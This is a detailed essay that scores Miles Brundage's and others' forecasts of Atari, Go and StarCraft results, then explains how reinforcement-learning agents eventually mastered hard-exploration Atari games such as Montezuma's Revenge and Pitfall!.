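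A score of 0.22 is also better than it sounds, because a forecaster who says 60% and is exactly right about the odds should still expect a score of 0.24 on that question. If all twelve of Brundage's probabilities had been exactly right, he should have expected about 0.20. Leaving out the doubtful forecast, his probabilities implied that between seven and eight of the eleven would come true, and seven did. He was fairly well calibrated but not confident enough about most questions to get a good score.

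By the same reasoning, the 0.11 on Atari averages and learning speed is partly luck. Given his stated probabilities, the expected score on those four questions was about 0.21. The two median forecasts overlap, since the range from 400% to 500% lies within the range from 300% to 500%, so one result settled both. That leaves three separate successes. If they were independent, his probabilities gave all three a chance of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 25%. Both median forecasts also depended on a single agent, Ape-X, which Brundage called "recently announced" in his review. If DeepMind had held Ape-X back for a few months, both would have failed and his overall score would have been 0.29.

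The verdict on learning speed was even less certain, because nobody was sure how much play A3C had used. Brundage judged by eye from a graph that Rainbow had passed A3C's final score within 10 million frames, 5% of Rainbow's 200 million. Bellemare first assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames, and he read the same graph as showing that Rainbow needed 7% or 8% of that, slightly too many for the forecast to be true. He then compared two other papers and arrived at about a billion frames for A3C, which made the forecast true by a wide margin. The larger figure is plausible. Bellemare calculated a rate of 180 frames a second, and if each of A3C's 16 processor cores ran at that rate, four days of training comes to almost exactly a billion frames. With the smaller figure, the forecast would have been false and Brundage's overall score would have been 0.26.

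### At equal computing power

Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best results but doubted that they were a good measure of progress in AI technology. He wrote that comparing Ape-X with earlier agents was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". He believed that the forecasts of average scores were all false if agents were compared at equal computing power.

Rainbow trained on one graphics processor for ten days, and Ape-X used one graphics processor and 376 ordinary processor cores for five days. In an earlier chart, Brundage had counted one graphics processor as equivalent to five ordinary ones. By this crude conversion, Ape-X used about 38 times as much computing as Rainbow, and its median score was not quite twice as high.

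If we judge the three forecasts of average scores at equal computing power, all three fail, and their squared gaps rise from 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16 to 0.64, 0.36 and 0.36. The overall score worsens from 0.22 to 0.31, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. The four forecasts on averages and learning speed, previously his best group, worsen from 0.11 to 0.36. The forecast of the mean is the closest call, because the agents that scored above 1,500% used 300 million frames, only somewhat more than the usual 100 or 200 million. If we count that forecast as correct and only the two median forecasts as wrong, the overall score is 0.29.

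Whether Brundage forecast Atari scores well depends mostly on a condition he didn't write down. Before making any of these forecasts, he had argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) that people should speak of several "states of the art" instead of one, and specify the hardware, data and human tuning behind each. He wrote that an algorithm's performance on an ordinary computer and its performance on the world's largest cluster were different things to measure, and he cited an earlier system that spread DQN over many machines. But he forecast only the best score, without specifying these conditions.

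There is a good case for holding computing power fixed. The trend he extended came close to doing so, since DQN, Rainbow and the best agent from Wang and colleagues all trained for about ten days on one graphics processor, with 200 million frames. Agents that played in parallel existed, but they had not scored much higher. A line through such results measures how fast researchers find better methods, not the effect of a sudden hundredfold increase in play. For this reason, Hessel and colleagues compared Rainbow only with agents on similar hardware. Fan later proposed that researchers compete for the best score within 200 million frames, because ever more training play makes the methods harder to use in the real world, where experience is hard to collect. It is also hard to keep multiplying play at that rate, as another 114-fold increase would take Ape-X from 12 years of play per game to almost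 1,400.

But a forecast of what programs will be able to do has to include extra computing, because laboratories spend more on it when they expect it to work. A forecaster who had ruled out extra computing and predicted about 250% for 2017 would have been close on Rainbow but badly wrong about the best agent in the world. Brundage's own 2015 paper says that a model of progress should include better hardware as a cause. It cites Katja Grace's estimate that, in several fields, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

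The two questions need separate forecasts, and Brundage could have made both by adding one line. His forecasts were true as he worded them, and it would be unfair to mark them false by adding the condition afterwards. They are still poor evidence that anyone could predict how fast methods would improve. Few people followed up his idea of modelling the inputs separately. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, noted that there had been few attempts to model AI progress and called for models with several inputs of the kind he had proposed.

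### What the trend line knew

Forecasting from a trend line means assuming that whatever has been raising scores will keep doing so, or that something equally good will replace it. In January 2017 there was decent evidence for this. Four of Rainbow's six parts were already public, including the two that turned out to matter most, and nobody had combined them all. Brundage didn't need to know which combination would work, because many researchers were trying and the trend line reflected their collective progress.

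The line could not show that the next large gain would come from 360 processor cores. We can estimate what would have happened without them. Among agents with one graphics processor and 200 million frames, the median rose from DQN's 79% in February 2015 to Rainbow's 223% in October 2017, or about 54 points a year. At that pace it would have reached 300% in early 2019. With constant percentage growth instead, it would have got there in mid-2018. This is a rough estimate from two points, but it suggests that on equal equipment Brundage was roughly six to fifteen months too early, which is a much smaller mistake than a score of 0.36 implies. (Brier scores give no credit for a near miss.)

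The trend line also didn't indicate when growth would stop. Brundage pointed out that scores must eventually reach a ceiling because test games have a time limit. He said that studying the 57 games in detail could give an estimate of that ceiling, but he hadn't done this. He also chose the width of his forecast ranges by judgment, although he knew of published methods for deriving error bars from how irregular past progress had been.

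In his review he concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those from expert opinion, gut feeling or the popularity of a research area. His results fit this, but there are few of them. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the experts, because people can draw a trend line only where somebody has measured steady progress for years, and questions about those areas are likely to be easier. Whenever he was wrong, he had expected too much. For example, he gave a 60% chance that a deep-learning program would finish in the top three of a StarCraft tournament, and the best one came fourth.

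Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest case where the trend line didn't help. It is one game of 57, and the median could rise from 172% to 434% without any agent scoring a point in it. Brundage had no trend for the game, so he relied on a few experts who were optimistic about AI in general, and later decided that he had deferred to them too much. The one encouraging result was in a 2016 paper that Bellemare co-wrote, where a single training run scored well over 120%, but other runs of the same program with different random starting conditions did not. Brundage had never said whether one lucky run would count, and he marked the forecast false.

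## Go and StarCraft, 2014 to 2019

Atari researchers published new scores every few months, so anyone could extrapolate the trend. Forecasters of Go and StarCraft mostly cared about a single event, a win over a top human player, and had less data. They had a long record of handicap games for Go programs, but almost no record for StarCraft II programs.

### Ten more years

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) put the number of possible moves at over 250 per turn, compared with roughly 40 in chess. They thought the bigger problem was judging who is ahead. A chess program can add up the value of the pieces, but nobody had found a comparable rule for Go.

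From about 2006, the best programs avoided the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays out many random games from it and counts how many end in a win. It concentrates on moves that have done well so far. The UCT search used on Atari in 2012 is a version of this method. By July 2014 the top programs were strong amateurs. One of them, Crazy Stone, had beaten a top professional with a handicap of four extra stones on the board at the start. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that progress had slowed in the last few years but that programs would "eventually" match the grandmasters, without giving a date.

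Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in May 2014 that it would take maybe ten years for a program to beat top human players without a handicap, but added that he did not like to make predictions. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that July, noted that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year (dan are the grades of strong players) and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate.

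The standard account became that experts had expected a program as strong as DeepMind's to arrive ten years later than it did. Google Research's *AlphaGo*, a blog post announcing the program, repeated this claim, as did Victoria Krakovna in Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016). Brundage objected in February 2016 that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that the pessimists were a selected few. He pointed to Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer who had extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage had also asked Michael Bowling, who built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling predicted it would take five years at most.

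| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita | 2011 | Superhuman play in 4 years | 1 year too early |
| Rémi Coulom | May 2014 | Maybe 10 years | 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom | July 2014 | About a decade, if the trend continues | 8 years too late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | July 2014 | Eventually | No date to check |
| Michael Bowling | Early 2015 | 5 years at most | Correct |

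Bowling's answer is slightly weaker evidence because Brundage first reported it after AlphaGo had beaten a professional. Brundage's own prediction is better documented. On 6 January 2015, he tweeted that DeepMind would probably make "some big progress on Go" in 2015 or 2016. He based this on a late 2014 paper, written partly by DeepMind researchers, which suggested to him that deep learning could help a lot.

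### AlphaGo

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The policy network looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability. According to Google's *AlphaGo*, another company post, DeepMind first trained the network on 30 million moves by human experts, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. Then the network played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made the moves that led to wins more likely. DeepMind used games of this kind to train the value network, which looks at a position and estimates the chance of winning from it.

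During a match, the search starts from the current position and follows moves that the policy network rates highly or that have done well so far. When it reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout to the end of the game, then uses the average to update its record of every move that led there. After many thousands of repetitions, AlphaGo plays the move that the search has tried most often. The policy network keeps the search from considering hundreds of bad moves, and the value network makes it less dependent on playouts. Schaeffer and colleagues had thought it best to "skip the evaluation process entirely", but AlphaGo evaluated positions with a network trained to do so.

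AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, a professional and three-time European champion, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) notes that no program had previously beaten a professional under regular tournament conditions. DeepMind published the result in January 2016. David Fotland, who had written a successful Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*.

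AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Before the match, Brundage plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics processors it used, and extended the line from two seconds of thinking per move to the equivalent of about five minutes. The extended line reached a rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee's level, without assuming any improvement to the program. On 1 March he gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and a 90% chance that the winner would win 4–1 or 5–0. AlphaGo won 4–1, and one of its moves in the second game astonished professionals. The squared gaps between his probabilities and the outcomes were 0.12 and 0.01, which are very good scores, although he noted that many people had expected AlphaGo to win. He also made the forecast only days before the match, when the Fan Hui games were already public.

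### How far ahead of the trend?

AI Impacts never said whether AlphaGo was a discontinuity. Its investigation of 38 trends did not include Go, though it did include chess, where it found no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The closest thing to a verdict is in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), which estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. Grace chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, that May. Progress could have been slow over the whole period and still very sudden at the end.

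We can estimate the size of the last step from handicap games. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* puts all players on one scale, where an amateur grade is worth one handicap stone, a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, and the highest professional grade equals 9 dan amateur. At the end of 1997, the leading program, Handtalk, won two of three games against strong amateurs who each gave it eleven stones. In 2014, Crazy Stone could beat a top professional when given four stones. By the site's conversion, this is a gain of about ten stones in sixteen and a half years, or 0.6 stones a year, and it left Crazy Stone 3.5 stones below the top professionals.

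Programs improving at 0.6 stones a year would have closed that gap in the spring of 2020, about four years after AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016. At Bostrom's rate of one dan a year, they would have closed it around the end of 2017, less than two years after the match. Neither lead is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. To be ten years ahead of the slower trend, AlphaGo would have had to be about 3.5 stones stronger than the best professionals in March 2016, which is hard to believe because it had just lost a game to Lee.

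This estimate is crude because it relies on a handful of games and assumes that a stone represents the same difference in strength at every level, though gaining one is probably harder near the top. It is consistent with Brundage's view that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. It also makes the ten-year forecasts look odd, since closing a gap of 3.5 stones in ten years would require little more than half the long-run rate of progress. Coulom may have expected the recent slowdown to continue. Bostrom's forecast of a decade is harder to reconcile with his own figure of one dan a year, unless he counted each of the nine professional grades as a full dan. If he did, he was about right on the trend but overestimated how far the best humans were above the programs.

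The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later defended a similar view in a written debate (Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky). Eliezer Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as strong evidence that AI can improve abruptly. Christiano told him that he was overestimating the size of the jump, and asked whether neural networks that evaluate positions had produced a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs over time.

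### What DeepMind spent

Trend lines of this kind also ignore inputs such as computing hardware. A Go event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui eleven months later ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Brundage used such figures to argue that AlphaGo and Crazy Stone belonged to different states of the art, as his 2015 paper used the term. Marc Bellemare made the same complaint about Ape-X two years later.

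DeepMind's own tests partly support him. When its researchers ran AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, the program's Elo rating ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. A 200-point lead in Elo means winning about three games in four, and an 800-point lead means winning about 99 in 100. Brundage judged the weakest version, which ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, to be only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best of the older programs. The AlphaGo team was also unusually large, with 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two working on its rival program, darkforest.

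But hardware can't be the whole explanation. On a single machine with eight graphics processors, AlphaGo was already far stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen and played at the level of a low-ranked professional. The biggest version of darkforest had 64 graphics processors, though fewer ordinary processors, and played at the level of a 5-dan amateur. AlphaGo's extra computers may well have been decisive against Fan Hui, who could probably have won some games against the single-machine version, but they explain much less of its lead over other programs.

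Extra hardware also helps only if programs can use it. According to computer-go.info, faster processors hardly helped Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, because the methods of the time made poor use of them. Monte Carlo tree search changed this, since a program can run its playouts on many processors at once. Neural networks then gave programmers at DeepMind and elsewhere another way to turn computing power into strength. Darkforest had gained two or three dan within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, reportedly with neural networks, briefly reached 7 dan on a public Go server in January 2016. The trend would probably have sped up without AlphaGo, though less dramatically.

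### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a computer game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies. Unlike Go players, they act simultaneously in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. They also have vastly more possible actions at any moment than Go players do.

In January 2017 Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought reinforcement learning, more hardware and more researchers might be enough, but that a win might also require big breakthroughs that were years away. He was unsure how best to measure success, because such a match could take many forms. By January 2018 he had made a bet on the forecast, and no professional was publicly known to have lost to an AI system.

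In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), 5–0 each. DeepMind had first trained it to imitate recorded human games, then had many versions of it play each other in a league. Each version played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft.

The matches took place in private, and DeepMind did not announce them until 24 January 2019. Read literally, Brundage's forecast came true twelve days before its deadline, with the win over Komincz on 19 December. Anyone who judged the forecast on 31 December would have wrongly marked it as false, although Brundage's Brier score would have been the same. A forecast about what a laboratory can do needs to specify whether the deadline applies to the event or to its publication.

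Players soon disputed how much the wins meant. Wünsch had not played his usual race (one of the game's three factions). AlphaStar could also take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around. DeepMind trained a version that had to use the camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement.

The other complaint was about speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than Komincz's 390. Critics replied that the average didn't show its bursts of speed. During battles, AlphaStar sometimes exceeded 1,000 actions a minute, and unlike human clicks, nearly all of its actions were precise and useful. The objection was fair, because some of the wins over Komincz came from controlling units in several places at once better than any person could, which makes them weaker evidence of strategic skill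 than the score suggests.

DeepMind answered both complaints in October 2019. A new version of AlphaStar had to use a camera view and had a tighter limit on its actions, which Wünsch had helped set. Playing anonymously online, it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It was not the best player in the world, and it still received data about the units in view directly from the game instead of from the screen image.

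### When the wording decides

Whether another forecast was right depends on these two details. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would reach various milestones. One milestone was beating the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, "given a video of the screen". The median answer was six years, or mid-2022.

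Rethink Priorities, a research organization, checked the survey in February 2023 and first counted this as achieved. A commenter objected that AlphaStar had beaten professionals but not clearly the best ones. It had won only two of three games against Joona Sotala ("Serral"), one of the world's top players, who was playing under heavy restrictions. Rethink Priorities accepted this and changed its verdict to false. The "video of the screen" condition alone would have justified that verdict, because Rethink Priorities thought that a program could use other data in training but had to rely on the video while playing, which AlphaStar didn't do.

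So the respondents were too optimistic about the question as they read it. If the survey had asked about beating a professional under any conditions, the milestone would have been reached after two and a half years, and a forecast of six years would have been much too pessimistic. Without the conditions, the six-year StarCraft forecast could be cited as an example of either mistake.

For the Go question, survey respondents estimated when a program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They were told that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 in his life, so the program would have to learn from about 1/2,000 as many games as AlphaGo. The median answer was 17.6 years, or early 2034. Rethink Priorities found no program that had done this by February 2023. The version of AlphaGo that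 DeepMind revealed in October 2017 doesn't qualify, because although it learned without any human games, it played huge numbers of games against itself.

This forecast may already be overdue, depending on how one summarizes the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, combining two ways of asking the question. Rethink Priorities took the median of the years in which respondents saw an even chance and got 8.5 years, a period that ended at the end of 2024. For StarCraft the two methods give similar results, six years and five. The survey asked when a task would be feasible for a leading laboratory that chose to attempt it. Few laboratories have had much reason to attempt this one, so if none has succeeded, that is weak evidence that none could.

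### Method, effort or difficulty

The Go forecasters of 2014 were partly wrong about the method. Schaeffer and colleagues expected tree search to improve through small amounts of hand-written Go knowledge, and did not mention deep networks. This view was reasonable in July 2014, because programmers only began to consider such networks for Go late that year. Brundage took the first results into account and got the direction right by January 2015.

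Effort probably explains more of the forecasting error. Until 2014, most Go programs came from individuals and small teams, and anyone extrapolating from their progress was assuming that this would continue. Alex Champandard, who followed AI in games, recalled that at a meeting of specialists about a year before AlphaGo, most had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone similar could speed up progress. They were right, but nobody seems to have estimated how likely Google was to make that effort. Without that estimate, they could not predict when the progress would come.

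For StarCraft, the effort was easier to foresee. DeepMind had announced in November 2016 that it would work on the game, two months before Brundage gave his 50% forecast. The difficulty was still uncertain, so 50% was sensible. His failed forecast about the annual StarCraft tournament, where hobbyists and university groups compete, was too optimistic about what small teams would do with deep learning in a year. DeepMind put its resources behind the same general approach and beat a professional 5–0 about a year later.

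## The games that held out and how they fell, 2015 to 2020

In the years when DeepMind's programs beat professionals at Go and StarCraft, the best median Atari score rose from 79% of the human baseline to more than 1,900%. But in six games, most agents still scored far below the baseline, and some did worse than random play. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues trained DQN on every game for comparison with their own agents in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), and it scored very poorly on these six.

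| Game | Random play | DQN | Human baseline | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 4,753 | Rare rewards |
| Venture | 0 | 55 | 1,188 | Rare rewards |
| Private Eye | 25 | 70 | 69,571 | Rare rewards |
| Pitfall! | −229 | −84 | 6,464 | Rare rewards and frequent penalties |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 806 | 12,327 | Rare and late rewards |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −26,402 | −4,337 | Late rewards |

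MuZero, which had higher average scores than Agent57, fell short of the human baseline on exactly these six games.

### Why agents scored so little

To leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open a door. If an agent plays at random and only one of the 18 actions is right at each step, its chance of taking k right actions in a row is 1 in 18^k, which is 1 in 1.9 million for five actions and 1 in 3.6 trillion for ten. DQN's 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, so random play of that length would complete a five-action sequence about 26 times, but would have only about one chance in 71,000 of ever completing a ten-action one. The odds are better in real games, because several actions often work equally well, but they still fall exponentially as the sequence gets longer. Extra play therefore helps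 little, and Ape-X's 114-fold increase makes up for fewer than two more actions in the sequence.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimated that random play earns about one reward per half a million steps, or roughly nine hours of continuous play. Random play could therefore reach the first key. At that rate, 50 million random decisions would earn about 100 rewards, although DQN's replay memory would hold only about two of them at a time. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, concluded that the early agents did not necessarily fail because of poor exploration, since later agents reliably reached about 2,500 points without any special exploration method. Scoring higher required much longer sequences of actions.

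According to *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019), Pitfall! has only 32 treasures scattered over 255 rooms, and many actions also lose the player a few points. Random play loses 229 points a game, while standing still loses none. If a treasure is worth between 2,000 and 5,000 points, an agent that wanders has to find one in every 9 to 22 games to match one that never moves. Agents therefore learned to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start. Reward clipping made this worse by counting every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. A trip with ten small penalties and a 4,000-point treasure at the end then scores −9, so the agent learns to avoid the trip even after it has found the treasure.

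In Skiing, the problem is that the only reward comes at the end of the run. The player steers downhill through gates, and the reward depends on the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate. An agent multiplies a future reward by its discount factor γ once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward 2,000 steps away (a little over two minutes of play) keeps 0.99^2000, or about 2 billionths, of its value. At 0.997 it keeps 0.25%, and at 0.9999 it keeps 82%. At the two lower settings, a gate missed early in a long run has almost no effect on what the agent learns.

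Using a discount factor of 0.9999 for every game makes learning harder. The agent weighs rewards over roughly the next 10,000 steps instead of the next 100, so its estimates vary much more and it needs more play to learn. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tried this setting across the whole suite while developing Agent57, training became very unstable and final scores were worse.

### Counting unfamiliar screens

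The 2016 paper by Bellemare and colleagues addressed rare rewards by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent gives itself for reaching unfamiliar situations. The obvious measure of familiarity, a count of how often the agent has seen each screen, would be zero for nearly every screen in most games because the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice.

They used a pseudo-count instead. A separate model learns to predict what screens look like, pixel by pixel, and so assigns each screen a probability. The program notes this probability, ρ, then trains the model on the screen once and notes the new probability, ρ′. If the screen is unfamiliar, a single look changes the model a lot. The pseudo-count is

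N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 1% to 2%, the pseudo-count is about 1. If it rises only from 1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 10. Similar screens share some of their count, so a familiar room no longer counts as new when only the skull has moved. The intrinsic reward is 0.05 / √(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. A completely new screen earns 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earns about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earns about 0.005.

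With this bonus, a version of DQN reached 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, while the same agent without it reached two. Its average score after 100 million frames was 3,439, or 72% of the human baseline. One run consistently scored 6,600, the result that had encouraged Brundage. But the method was fragile. A3C with the same kind of bonus averaged only 1,127 points, and 142 when the program treated each lost life as the end of a game. The bonus also did nothing for Pitfall!, where A3C averaged −156 with it.

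Bellemare and colleagues thought that better density models (the models that assign the probabilities) could bring quick progress. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) tried a neural network as the density model, but Ecoffet and colleagues list the resulting agent at 2,514 points, below the original. According to Burda and colleagues, several other groups matched the 2016 result over the next two years but exceeded it only when they gave the agent outside help.

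### Learning from human players

Recordings of people playing the game helped agents most. In May 2018, researchers presented two agents that learned from human play, one of them from YouTube videos. For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues list scores of 41,098 for the YouTube agent and 29,384 for the other. In Pitfall!, the YouTube agent scored 76,813, almost twelve times the human baseline, and the other agent scored 3,997.

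Salimans and Chen needed only one recording. Their agent begins each practice game from a saved position near the end of the recording, where a reward is only a few actions away. Once the agent scores as well from there as the human did, the program moves the starting position slightly earlier, and it repeats this until the agent plays the whole game. The number of tries needed then grows linearly with the number of actions instead of exponentially. In the ten-action example, the agent needs about 18 tries to find each action, starting with the last, for a total of about 180 instead of 3.6 trillion. The agent's best score was 74,500, slightly more than the 71,500 in the recording.

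These agents showed that a network could play Montezuma's Revenge well once someone had found the route. But they had not found the route themselves, and most researchers used the game to test whether an agent could.

### Random network distillation

In October 2018, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first agent to beat the human baseline in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. This was ten months after the deadline for Brundage's failed forecast.

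The method uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, so its output for a given screen is arbitrary but fixed. The second is trained to predict the first network's output on the screens the agent visits. Its predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar screens than for familiar ones, and the size of the error is the intrinsic reward. This requires much less computation than pseudo-counts when many copies of a game run in parallel.

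Some earlier agents earned a bonus whenever they failed to predict the next screen, which rewarded them for staying near anything random. The standard example is an agent that finds a television showing static and never leaves it. When Burda and colleagues trained an agent of this kind on Montezuma's Revenge, it went back and forth between two rooms, because randomness in its controls made it impossible to predict which side of the boundary it would be on next. In random network distillation, the correct answer depends only on the current screen, so the agent can learn it and the error eventually shrinks.

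The agent averaged 8,152 points after about 2 billion frames, and 10,070 in a larger run with 1,024 copies of the game. The best single game reached 17,500 points, in a run that had visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. Agents of this type found more than half the rooms even without access to the score.

Burda and colleagues reported the agent's limits. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the final room is behind two doors. The agent therefore has to leave two easier doors closed and forgo the immediate reward for opening them, which it did only rarely and by chance. It scored −3 in Pitfall! and about 12% of the human baseline in Private Eye. It beat the baseline in Venture with a score of 1,859, but Ape-X had already done so with 1,813 and no novelty bonus.

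### Go-Explore and the saved games

About a month later, a team at Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore. Ecoffet and colleagues argued that novelty bonuses have two weaknesses. The first, which they call detachment, is that an agent may explore part of one area, turn to another, and later have no reason to return, because it has used up the novelty on the way to the unexplored part. The second, derailment, comes from the random actions that agents take while practising. If it takes 500 exact decisions to reach the edge of the explored area, and the agent acts at random 1% of the time, it will get there without a random action in only 0.7% of its attempts.

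Go-Explore avoids both by keeping an archive of places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey, and treats screens that look the same at this size as one place. It then repeats the same few steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, with a preference for those it has visited or picked less often.
2. Load the saved game from that place.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one.
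4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace old routes with better ones.

This phase uses no neural network. It produces fixed sequences of actions, which work only if the game runs identically every time. In a second phase, a network learns from the best sequences using Salimans and Chen's method, with Go-Explore's recordings in place of a human's. The program adds randomness during this phase, so the network has to learn to cope with small changes.

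Go-Explore's final agents averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With game-specific information about the character's position, the room, the level and the keys, they averaged 666,474, and the best one scored 18 million, against a human record of 1.2 million. But all levels after the third are nearly identical, so the higher scores mostly measure how long an agent can repeat the same level without dying. In Pitfall!, Go-Explore averaged 59,494 points with the character's position and the room number. Without that information it found about 22 rooms and no treasure, because many rooms look alike in the shrunken screen images it used to tell places apart.

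The announcement started an argument about whether the result counted, because Go-Explore could reload the game at any point, which human players and the agents it had beaten could not do. Reloading also greatly reduced the amount of play needed. Among the runs without game-specific information that finished the first level, doing so took 640 million frames on average. Ecoffet and colleagues estimate that it would have taken 33 billion if the program had replayed each route from the start. Critics also objected that a deterministic game rewards memorization.

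The usual remedy for memorization is sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues recommended in 2017. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. If a memorized sequence changes action 20 times, all 20 changes happen on time in only 0.3% of games. The tests in the original Go-Explore announcement used only a random period of inaction at the start. For the 2019 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues added sticky actions to the second phase and to all final tests, and the agents without game-specific information still completed the first level 99.8% of the time.

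They answered the rest of the objection by distinguishing two kinds of problem. In the first, a program has to learn in an unpredictable world from the beginning. In the second, which they said would include most practical uses of reinforcement learning, it trains in a simulator, where it makes sense to save, reload and switch off randomness if the finished agent can do without these aids. They said that few researchers had considered which kind Atari was supposed to represent, proposed separate benchmarks for each, and limited their own claims to tests where only the finished agent faces randomness.

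This is a fair answer for anyone who wants a working robot and has a good simulator. It doesn't make the scores comparable with those of Burda and colleagues, whose agent faced sticky actions throughout training and never reloaded a game. Ecoffet and colleagues also described a case where their approach would fail, in which an agent must cross a busy highway. In a deterministic simulator, the agent will find a gap in the traffic that is always there and run across, and never learn to use the bridge. They proposed fixing this by training a network to play its way back to promising places instead of reloading. *First return, then explore* (2020), the revised account that *Nature* published in 2021, includes a version that does this and tests all agents with both sticky actions and periods of inaction. Fan notes that Go-Explore did poorly in games such as Breakout and Boxing, so it was also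 less general than its average suggests.

### R2D2 and Never Give Up

Meanwhile, average scores kept rising without progress on the hold-outs. R2D2, a DeepMind agent from 2019, combined Ape-X's parallel actors with a recurrent network, which gives the agent a memory of earlier frames. Its median score was 1,921%, more than four times Ape-X's, and it beat the human baseline on 52 games. It had no novelty bonus, and of the six difficult games it beat the baseline only in Venture.

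Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built on R2D2 in *Never Give Up*. They wanted an intrinsic reward that would not disappear once the agent had seen everything near the start, because the agent may need to pass through familiar rooms many times to reach new ones. Their agent measures novelty in two ways. It keeps a list of situations from the current game and earns a reward for reaching one that differs from those on the list. The list is empty at the start of each game, so the agent can earn rewards in the same rooms again. The program then uses random network distillation to multiply this reward by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher for screens that have been rare throughout training.

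The agent compares situations using a network trained to predict, from two successive screens, which action the agent took between them. The network need not encode things the agent can't affect, because they don't help with this prediction. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. Their agent learned to explore the maze systematically, while one with a plain novelty bonus learned little more than to avoid the walls, because the changing colours made every screen new.

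An agent that always seeks novelty may neglect the score, so a single network learns 32 policies, or ways of playing, at once. One policy aims only at points, and the others add an intrinsic reward for novelty, with weights that increase up to 0.3. The researchers report the score of the points-only policy, which benefits from what the network learned while exploring.

In February 2020, Never Give Up became the first agent to score in Pitfall! without demonstrations, game-specific features or saved games. It averaged 8,400 points and crossed 14 rooms before reaching its first treasure. In Private Eye it reached 100,000 points, well above the human baseline. However, the researchers had chosen some of the agent's settings by testing on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!. Seeking novelty also hurt its performance in ordinary games. Its median human-normalized score was about 1,350%, lower than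 R2D2's, and its Beam Rider score was barely a third of R2D2's. It beat the human baseline on 51 games, one fewer than R2D2.

### Agent57

A month later, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues presented Agent57, which made four changes to Never Give Up.

The range of discount factors across the 32 policies is wider. The policy that maximizes only points now has a discount factor of 0.9999, so it can learn from rewards that come minutes later. The most exploratory policy uses 0.99 because intrinsic rewards arrive at almost every step, so it doesn't need to look far ahead.

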